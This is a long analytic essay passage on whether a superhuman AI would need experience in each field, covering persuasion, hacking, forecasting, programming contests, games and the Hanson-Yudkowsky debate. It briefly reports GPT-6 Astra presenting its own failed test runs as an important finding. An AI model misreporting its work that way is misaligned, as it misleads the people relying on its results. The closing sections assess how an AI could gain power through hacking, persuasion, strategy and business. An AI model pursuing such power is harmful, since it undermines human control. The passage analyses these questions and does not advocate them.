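The second model's field-specific training helped much less with models that AI companies had already given extensive general training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, with an average gain of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from. The models may also have already learned most of what the field-specific training teaches.

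The researchers conclude more broadly that post-training matters more than size, but this doesn't quite mean that experience matters more than general capability. Their most striking example is two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, one of which was 3.5 points more persuasive. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them. The newer version may have had better general training and no extra practice at persuasion.

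Hacking provides a second comparison. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, but also trained a version that kept it. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the version that kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%.

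The step from K3 to the released K3.1 Pro multiplied the odds of success by about 8.5, and the cyberattack material multiplied them by a further 2.2. These figures don't establish that general improvement mattered far more than field-specific material, because only the second comes from a fair comparison. K3.1 Pro differs from K3 in many ways. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two probably share the same base, and the new model had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Some of that was presumably programming, which is closely related to hacking. If the base is the same, the cuts also left in place whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks.

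Still, the released model did well without the removed material, which suggests that a capable programmer, human or artificial, can learn a good deal about breaking software from knowing how it works. But high scores on general tests did not guarantee hacking ability. The Decoder reports that K3 came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, while an independent British test found it far behind them at hacking.

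### General and specialised systems on one task

Competitive programming is a good field for comparing general and specialised systems because a computer can check the answers. In 2024 OpenAI entered a model called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. The company had given a general reasoning model extra training in programming, and its researchers had designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit in the contest. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the procedure grouped and ranked them. Under the normal rules, o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field.

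OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 wrote only 1,000 programs per problem, chose among them with a much simpler method, and scored above the gold-medal threshold within the usual limit of 50 submissions. During training it had learned some of the researchers' tricks by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

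During its reinforcement learning, o3 almost certainly practised on a great many programming problems, but it had no strategy designed by people for one particular contest. Its success is often described as a victory of general ability over specialised training. A better reading is that enough practice across a broad field made such a hand-designed strategy unnecessary.

Hand-made methods can still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download. They had it write many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn, much as o1-ioi's designers had done. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026)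 takes specialisation further, with a large collection of contest problems, artificial examples and reinforcement learning that rewards working programs. As with persuasion, specialised methods seem to help most when the general model is weaker.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break any promise. Meta's Cicero, a specialised system, was the first AI to play it at a human level with full negotiation. Its designers trained it on records of more than 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages, and added a planning program that had improved by playing against itself. In 40 games against people in 2022, Cicero scored more than double the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

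General models can now play the whole game without such training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and colleagues gave ordinary language models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and move. Even fairly small models could finish a game, and larger ones usually did better. But they played against other models, which may be easier to deceive than experienced people, so the results don't show whether a general model could match Cicero against experienced human players.

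DeepMind's AlphaZero is an extreme example of experience without general ability. It started chess with only the rules and no human games. DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and that after four hours it surpassed Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi, but AlphaZero had to start from scratch each time because nothing it had learned about chess carried over.

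General language models have been much weaker at chess. In 2023 independent testers rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct at about 1750, the level of a decent club player. Two years later o3, a far better reasoner, won a tournament for language models without losing a game, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed its rating at about 1200. If his guess is roughly right, greater general ability had not produced better chess. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a much smaller network of the same general type on 10 million games, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones.

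These results favour field-specific training, but general models have improved greatly since 2025 and are probably better at chess too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. This improvement may come from better general reasoning or from training on similar games.

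### Forecasting against the best people

In forecasting, AI systems can be compared directly with the superforecasters and other professionals. Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between teams of AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

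| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that does not prove the two teams are equally good. Judging from the p-value, the true difference could be about six points in either direction, which is still much less than the professionals' lead in 2025. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the previous season.

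In forecasting tournaments that anyone can enter, some bots already rank above nearly everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people.

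In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim, based on the institute's continuously updated forecasting test. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute therefore has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable every month. The objection is fair, but the Metaculus results do not depend on old human scores and also suggest that the gap has almost closed.

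Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that, by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than the market price, and none had reliably beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. So on these questions, a model can look as good as a superforecaster by staying close to the market price, and a tie between them is weak evidence that either has great insight.

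Most of the best AI forecasters are ordinary frontier models with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a long process of research (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). These systems are not purely general, because the scaffold contains some of what human forecasters have learned about good method. The scaffold seems to matter. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly tied with them. Many bots run on the same few commercial models, so part of the gap between the best bots and the full group probably comes from what their makers added, though luck also affects which bots rank highest.

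Alexander also met the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are hard to judge because people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences. The tournaments are better evidence, since they score every entrant on the same questions.

These systems needed little forecasting-specific experience compared with people. A general model with a good scaffold can nearly match a team of professionals with long records. But forecasting on Metaculus doesn't require secret information, allies or practical skill, and much of the relevant knowledge is online.

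### Ordinary work and mathematics

Epoch AI has tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who handed in the same work would have had to revise it, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the job.

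The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as programming, and worst where they had to use judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics before it designed one, but still included far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. In a small research project, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

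In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of general capability. Something the index does not measure must therefore have greatly affected how useful the models were.

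That something could be experience with this kind of work, but not all the failures look like inexperience. A careful scientist from any field would have wondered why so many runs had returned nothing. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart fits the explanation better, because designers learn what to leave out from years of reactions from readers and editors. The test also compares the models with people who have learned Epoch's standards by working there. To measure the value of that experience, Epoch would need to give the same tasks to capable new hires on their first day.

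The models can improve at such work without practising it at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step.

Models have done far more than this in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which met only 65% of Epoch's requirements, has helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Such results helped change the mind of de Neufville, who had doubted that language models could produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge.

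A model that helps a mathematician solve a problem might not be able to solve it alone, because the mathematician's guidance could contribute a great deal. Professional mathematicians have a good sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which could save a model from many dead ends. They can also recognise a correct proof, whereas someone without training might reject it or accept a wrong one. To measure the effect of this guidance, researchers would have to test the same model on the same problems with an expert guide, with a guide who knew no mathematics, and with no guide.

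Training in mathematics probably contributed a great deal as well. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check many answers, and some whole proofs, quickly and without mistakes. A model can therefore get far more feedback than any student, and better feedback than most professionals. This training comes close to fully meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. Developers have not published a comparison of the same model with and without its mathematical training, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of this ability comes from general reasoning.

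Three other differences could explain the contrast between the open problems and the tasks at Epoch, so it does not show that mathematics needs ability and office work needs experience. Models have probably had much more useful practice at mathematics. A mathematical problem also has a precise goal, while the goal of a good chart depends partly on what its readers have in mind. Finally, a model can fail at a proof many times and still succeed, whereas Epoch's staff judged the work it handed in.

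### Experience hidden in the training data

A developer who says that a model had no special training in a field usually means that nobody set out to train it for that field. The model may still have read more about the field than any human specialist, which is a problem for all these comparisons.

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 11 trillion words. If only one word in 100,000 was about negotiating contracts, that would still be about 110 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need some 7,500 hours to read them, about as long as the best Berlin violinists had practised by the age of 18.

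A model's experience in a field can go unnoticed, and chess may be an example. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct surprised many people in 2023 by playing reasonably well, though it was only supposed to predict text. Later that year, OpenAI's researchers mentioned in a paper's appendix that the pre-training data for GPT-4, a related model, had included chess games by players rated at least 1800. If the earlier model had similar data, it had trained on at least thousands of good games. Many other skills that seem to appear without relevant training may have a similar explanation.

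Post-training also makes it harder to separate a model's general capability from its training in a field. Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained on hundreds of kinds of task, and other companies rarely publish a full list of the tasks they use. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as a school can prepare its students for the SAT. Researchers on the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth had a milder form of this problem, but they could ask the children what they had studied.

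New questions solve only part of this problem. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. But the model could have read decades of news and much of what superforecasters have written about their methods. Similarly, a model cannot copy an old solution to a new programming olympiad problem, but it could have practised on thousands of problems like it.

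A better approach is to invent a task that resembles nothing in the training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, is one such attempt. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This is the best evidence so far that a general model can learn something unfamiliar from very little experience. It is limited evidence about business or war, because the puzzles are small, the rules do not change and the player soon finds out whether an action worked. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar puzzles.

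Filtering the training data is a more direct way to test how much a model's ability in a particular field depends on training in that field. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro are a first step, but a cleaner test would remove all material about a field before pre-training and then compare the model with an otherwise identical one. This would be expensive and difficult. Removing everything about negotiation, for example, would mean removing most novels, court records and news, which would damage the model's general knowledge of people. For a broad field such as politics, it may be impossible to separate general capability from experience.

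Recorded experience is also incomplete. People write far more about successful companies than about those that failed in their first year, so a model that learns from these records has the same selection problem as a researcher who interviews only champions. Much useful knowledge, such as why a minister changed his mind or which machine in a factory tends to jam, never reaches the public record. An account of a negotiation also doesn't show what would have happened if one side had asked for more. These gaps matter less in mathematics, because a published proof contains nearly everything needed to check and use it.

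## Whether a superhuman general AI would need experience in each field

Today's models have read so much that none of them shows how a system with great general ability and no experience would perform. People who think such a system would need years in each field therefore tend to argue from human experts. Their argument has four premises:

1. Among the best people in a field, general ability explains little of the difference in performance.
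2. More general ability would therefore do little to improve performance at that level.
3. This also holds for ability far above the human range.
4. The best people needed years of experience to become so good, and an AI would need them too.

### What correlations among people leave out

Premise 1 fits chess, where fluid reasoning explained only 1 or 2% of the variance in skill among ranked players. It fits science less well, because mathematics scores at age 13 still predicted patents and publications among people with the same highest degree. Premise 2 does not follow even in chess, because limiting a sample to the best players weakens the correlation between ability and skill, even when extra ability still helps each player just as much.

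Premise 3 extends a relationship found in people to a mind unlike any person's, and the chess figures show why this makes little sense. With a correlation of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 148 rating points, a ranked player who is one standard deviation better at reasoning is rated about 21 points higher on average. At that rate, a gain of 400 points would take 19 standard deviations, or an IQ of about 390. But IQ describes where someone ranks among other people, and on a bell curve the highest IQ among eight billion people would be only about 195. Nobody knows what an IQ of 390 would mean or how it would affect someone's chess.

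Studies that compare people also cannot measure the benefit of abilities that no person has. No player in these studies could examine a million positions a second, so the studies could not have found that doing so helps, although chess programs show that it helps enormously. An AI might also keep hundreds of facts in mind at once, while people manage about seven items, and correlations among people cannot show how much that would help in business or politics.

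Sotala gives another reason to doubt that ability stops being useful just above the human level. Human intelligence is limited by the width of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of nerve signals. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at the same point. He accepts that the benefits may have been diminishing all along, so the argument counts against a ceiling at the human level but does not show how much there is to gain above it.

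The only real example of a much larger gap in general ability is the one between species. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work. Replying to a similar argument, the economist Robin Hanson said the key human advantage was culture, which lets people build on one another's discoveries. Both could be right, since neither a person raised alone nor a chimpanzee raised in a university would invent much. The comparison suggests that greater general ability helps largely by making it possible to learn more from other people's experience.

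Premise 4 contains the real case for experience, and it does not depend on the correlations. Suppose a scientist has a million equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. If she tests the explanations one at a time, she will need about 500,000 experiments on average. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, she will need 20. Even a far more intelligent mind could not reliably identify the right explanation with fewer, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 524,000 possibilities. Ability can therefore reduce the experience a learner needs by a huge factor, but not to zero.

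### Insight and accumulated knowledge

A central issue in a long argument between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was how far ability could replace accumulated knowledge. They began the argument on a shared blog in 2008, continued it in person in 2011, and published it as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky thought an AI that could redesign itself might become far more capable than anyone else within weeks or even hours. He stressed insights, meaning pieces of knowledge that make a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics.

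Hanson thought that most progress comes from many small improvements. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team should have raced ahead of everyone else if a few big insights were enough, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would have helped the team little, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

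Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether an AI would need knowledge than about how quickly a general advantage in thinking would let it acquire that knowledge. Even in the scenario Hanson rejected, the AI starts out knowing almost nothing and has to learn, but it learns so well that after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together. According to a summary in the book, Hanson put the chance that a hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

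They also disagreed about what to conclude from g, the common factor in human mental abilities. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky took it as a sign that powerful general principles of thinking remain to be discovered. Hanson replied that abilities could be correlated for more mundane reasons. People who are good at different things may marry and have children who are good at both, or some brains may have a better chemical supply that helps with everything. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a feature that others lack. If he was right, g is weak evidence about what a better-designed mind could do.

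Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules until it could find no more useful changes. He concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible, but Yudkowsky called Cyc's contents fake knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. He argued that a chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would lose nearly everything. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word became a random symbol.

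Later progress has partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 2011 Hanson predicted that superintelligent systems would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", which is a good description of today's language models. But these models acquired their knowledge through a general method of learning, while entering facts by hand was a dead end, as Yudkowsky expected. Neither development tests Yudkowsky's main claim, which was about an AI that redesigns itself.

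### Fast thinking and slow feedback

Computers could probably think far faster than brains. Yudkowsky estimates that a speed-up of at least a million times is physically possible, which would allow a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He limits this to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world. If a project takes a person nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for results, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes but still have to wait a year for the results.

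Sotala reports that Bill Hibbard objected to the idea of rapid AI progress, arguing that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Hibbard drew on Matt Mahoney's argument that intelligence depends on both computing resources and knowledge, so more computing resources cannot fully make up for a lack of knowledge.

Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from records. Serious chess players spend more time studying old games than playing. They try to predict a grandmaster's next move, then check it and, if they were wrong, work out what they missed. An AI could do the same with millions of games at once, or with emails, videos and forum discussions posted online. An earlier version of his paper notes that the Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total before it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional since 1995 (Sotala). Sotala concludes that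 the need for interaction would not necessarily slow an AI's learning much.

This is a good answer for fields with plentiful records, but predicting what an expert did next mainly teaches a learner to imitate experts. To become better than them, the learner also has to find out which of their choices were mistakes. In chess and Go, a program can do this by playing on from the position, but nobody can replay a merger or a peace negotiation to see how a different choice would have turned out.

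Sotala also questions whether research on deliberate practice applies to the most important fields. Ericsson limited the concept to fields with objective measures, highly developed skills and strong competition. He excluded most ordinary jobs, including those of business managers, engineers and consultants. Sotala observes that the fields with clear measures are also the ones that narrow AI could master in 2017 without general intelligence. If general ability stops mattering only in fields where narrow AI can succeed, that is weak evidence about fields that need general ability.

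Ericsson's evidence is fairly described as limited to fields with clear measures of performance, but that does not show that ability matters more in other fields. A clever newcomer to a field without clear measures also gets little information about what works. The two kinds of field have become less distinct since 2017, because general models can now write essays and plan research, with mixed results.

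Sotala claims, more ambitiously, that a better mind could find regularities where people see only chance. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. In 2015 researchers found that a simple statistical model could judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends could. Both improvements, however, needed a great deal of data, such as readings from weather stations, as well as better analysis.

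Some things may also be unpredictable for any mind. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Sotala accepts such limits but doubts that people are close to them. The superforecasters' predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' predictions 100 days ahead, so ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit on those questions. But this comparison doesn't show how much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be, and Tetlock and Gardner found that accuracy falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

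Greater intelligence also would not remove many physical limits. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and the same power stations would produce no more energy. He adds that many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double no more than a couple of times. His example is a good reason not to treat intelligence as the ability to achieve any goal. But an AI competing with people would face the same physical limits as they do, so those limits alone would not stop it from outcompeting them.

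### Arguments from 2025 and later evidence

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and programming. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more with the help of a proof checker.

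Silver and Sutton therefore support the first half of premise 4, that a system needs experience to go far beyond people, but not the idea that this must take years. AlphaProof is a favourable case, though, because a proof checker gives quick and reliable feedback. Silver and Sutton also want AI systems to learn from signals such as a student's exam results, which might arrive only once a term.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the more practical complaint that language models do not learn on the job. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Human employees become valuable because they remember their failures and pick up many small improvements over months. This difference may best explain why a brilliant system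 could be less useful than an experienced worker of ordinary ability.

GPT-6 Astra's 2026 score on ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of Patel's complaint, since it shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules within a single session. But Patel was concerned with whether a model could keep such lessons and build on them for months, which the score does not show.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stressed limits outside the AI system. They argued that organisations change slowly, that much of their knowledge is unwritten, and that people will test AI cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

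The forecasting prediction has held so far, but the best bots on Metaculus now nearly tie with the professionals, and a clear and lasting lead by the bots would refute it. The large persuasion study does not test the other prediction, because changing a political opinion is very different from acting against one's own interests.

### Four sources of experience

These writers often mean different things by "experience". It helps to separate four sources of it, because an AI could gain experience from some almost at once and from others only slowly.

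| Source | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's records | Reports of past software flaws | Gaps, and little evidence of what would have happened otherwise |
| Simulation | A chess program that plays itself | Errors in the simulated world |
| The system's own practice | Sales calls to real customers | Slow results and costly mistakes |
| Current local facts | Which supplier is short of money | Access, and facts that go out of date |

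An AI can simulate chess perfectly because the rules fully define the game. Sotala points out that an AI can simulate people only as accurately as it currently understands them, so it needs outside data to check its predictions. If a war game wrongly assumes that the enemy will surrender once it loses its capital, an AI that plays a million rounds will learn to capture capitals, which won't make the real enemy surrender.

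General ability substitutes least well for local facts. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 100,000 years. A superhuman intelligence would be no better than a child at guessing it, but it might find a flaw in the software that makes the password unnecessary, or persuade someone to reveal it. High ability often helps by making it easier to find a plan that does not require the missing fact.

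### What many copies could learn together

An AI could gain experience faster than a person because its developers can copy it. If a thousand copies practised selling for the same ten hours and then pooled what they had learned, together they would have 10,000 hours of practice, about as much as the best Berlin violinists had by early adulthood. Patel has doubts about current models, but he expects that copies able to learn on the job and combine their lessons might soon become superintelligent without any further improvement in their design.

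The 10,000 hours may be worth less than they seem if the copies all learn the same thing. Copies that sell the same product in the same week face the same economy and probably make similar mistakes. If the correlation between any two copies' results is only 0.1, they can estimate average success from a thousand attempts about as precisely as from ten independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1)). They would learn more by trying different methods on different products, though that week's economy would still affect them all.

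Some lessons also have to be learned in order. Suppose an AI that runs a company must learn ten lessons, each of which depends on the last and takes a year to show results. For example, it has to find out which product people will buy before it can learn what makes them buy it again. A thousand copies of the AI would still need ten years, and so would an AI that thought faster, because neither change would make the results arrive sooner. Yudkowsky quotes a saying among programmers that "nine women can't have a baby in one month" to argue that faster minds are worth more than extra ones, but thinking faster doesn't shorten a pregnancy either.

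A better mind might shorten the ten years by needing fewer lessons, or by finding early signs of a result that normally takes a year to appear. The copies might also save time by preparing for every possible result at once. If each lesson has two possible outcomes, they could run one version of the first experiment, two of the second, four of the third, and so on, for a total of 1,023 experiments, and complete all ten lessons in one year. With ten possible outcomes for each lesson, they would need more than a billion experiments. This method could work for cheap laboratory tests, but not for governing a country, because there is only one country to experiment on.

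### Experience in five power-relevant fields

The entries in this table are judgements about how easily an AI could get each kind of experience in fields where great skill could bring power.

| Field | Records | Simulation | Usual wait for results of practice | Local facts it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Many | Good | Seconds to days | The target's systems and accounts |
| Research | Many | Excellent in mathematics, partial elsewhere | Seconds to years | Unpublished results, how the equipment behaves |
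| Persuasion | Many | Partial | Minutes to months | What a person believes and whom they trust |
| Strategy | Few and biased | Poor | Months to decades | Opponents' plans, often secret |
| Business | Many, mostly about successes | Partial | Hours to years | Customers, staff and suppliers |

Of all the fields, hacking probably requires the least experience that is slow to acquire. An AI can install a copy of the target's software, attack it thousands of times and see immediately whether it got in. Sotala lists software security with mathematics as a field that an AI could largely master without contact with the outside world. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results also suggest that general programming skill helps a lot with hacking. Attacking a particular bank is harder, because the AI would have to learn how the bank's systems are arranged, and a clumsy attempt could alert the bank's defenders.

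Research varies more than any of the other fields in how long it takes to check an idea. A mathematician can do it by thinking, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios in the debate with Hanson, an AI orders custom proteins over the internet and receives them within 72 hours. That would allow about 120 rounds of experiments a year. At a million times human speed, the AI would have more than 8,000 years of thinking time between rounds, so it could probably choose each experiment extremely well. But a trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years would still take five years. AI research also depends on experiments, but these run on computers and often finish within hours or weeks.

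In persuasion, an AI can get quick feedback on whether a conversation has changed someone's mind, and it can talk to thousands of people at once. If it found enough willing people, it could hold as many conversations in one afternoon as the large persuasion study used to train its model for choosing replies. Lasting loyalty takes longer to win and to measure. A campaign manager may need months to learn whether voters still trust a candidate, and a diplomat may need years to earn a foreign minister's trust. General ability and practice on strangers would help with both, but neither would provide the history that the people involved share.

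Military strategy offers the least experience to learn from. Major wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the winners write many of the records. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless group warfare with poker as fields where the best moves reliably improve the odds, even though the outcome remains uncertain. An AI might therefore do well by reasoning carefully about supplies, geography and what each side wants. But its opponents would hide their plans and change them once they noticed a pattern.

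But the AI would only need to be a better strategist than its human rivals, who also have little experience of major wars. Where people learn little from experience, a newcomer has less to catch up on. An inexperienced AI might therefore make many strategic mistakes and still beat experienced people, provided it had equally good information and someone gave it command.

In business, by contrast, people often learn real lessons from experience, but slowly and out of public view. An AI could test a thousand advertisements in a day, but it might need years to learn whether a new factory will be profitable. Human insiders therefore have a larger head start than in strategy, which fits the finding that founders with experience in their industry were more likely to build one of the fastest-growing companies. An AI would not have to repeat all those years if a company shared its files and its employees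 answered questions. It could then combine what hundreds of people know, which no single founder can do. It would still have to discover what they had never noticed or written down, and a rival company would have no reason to help.
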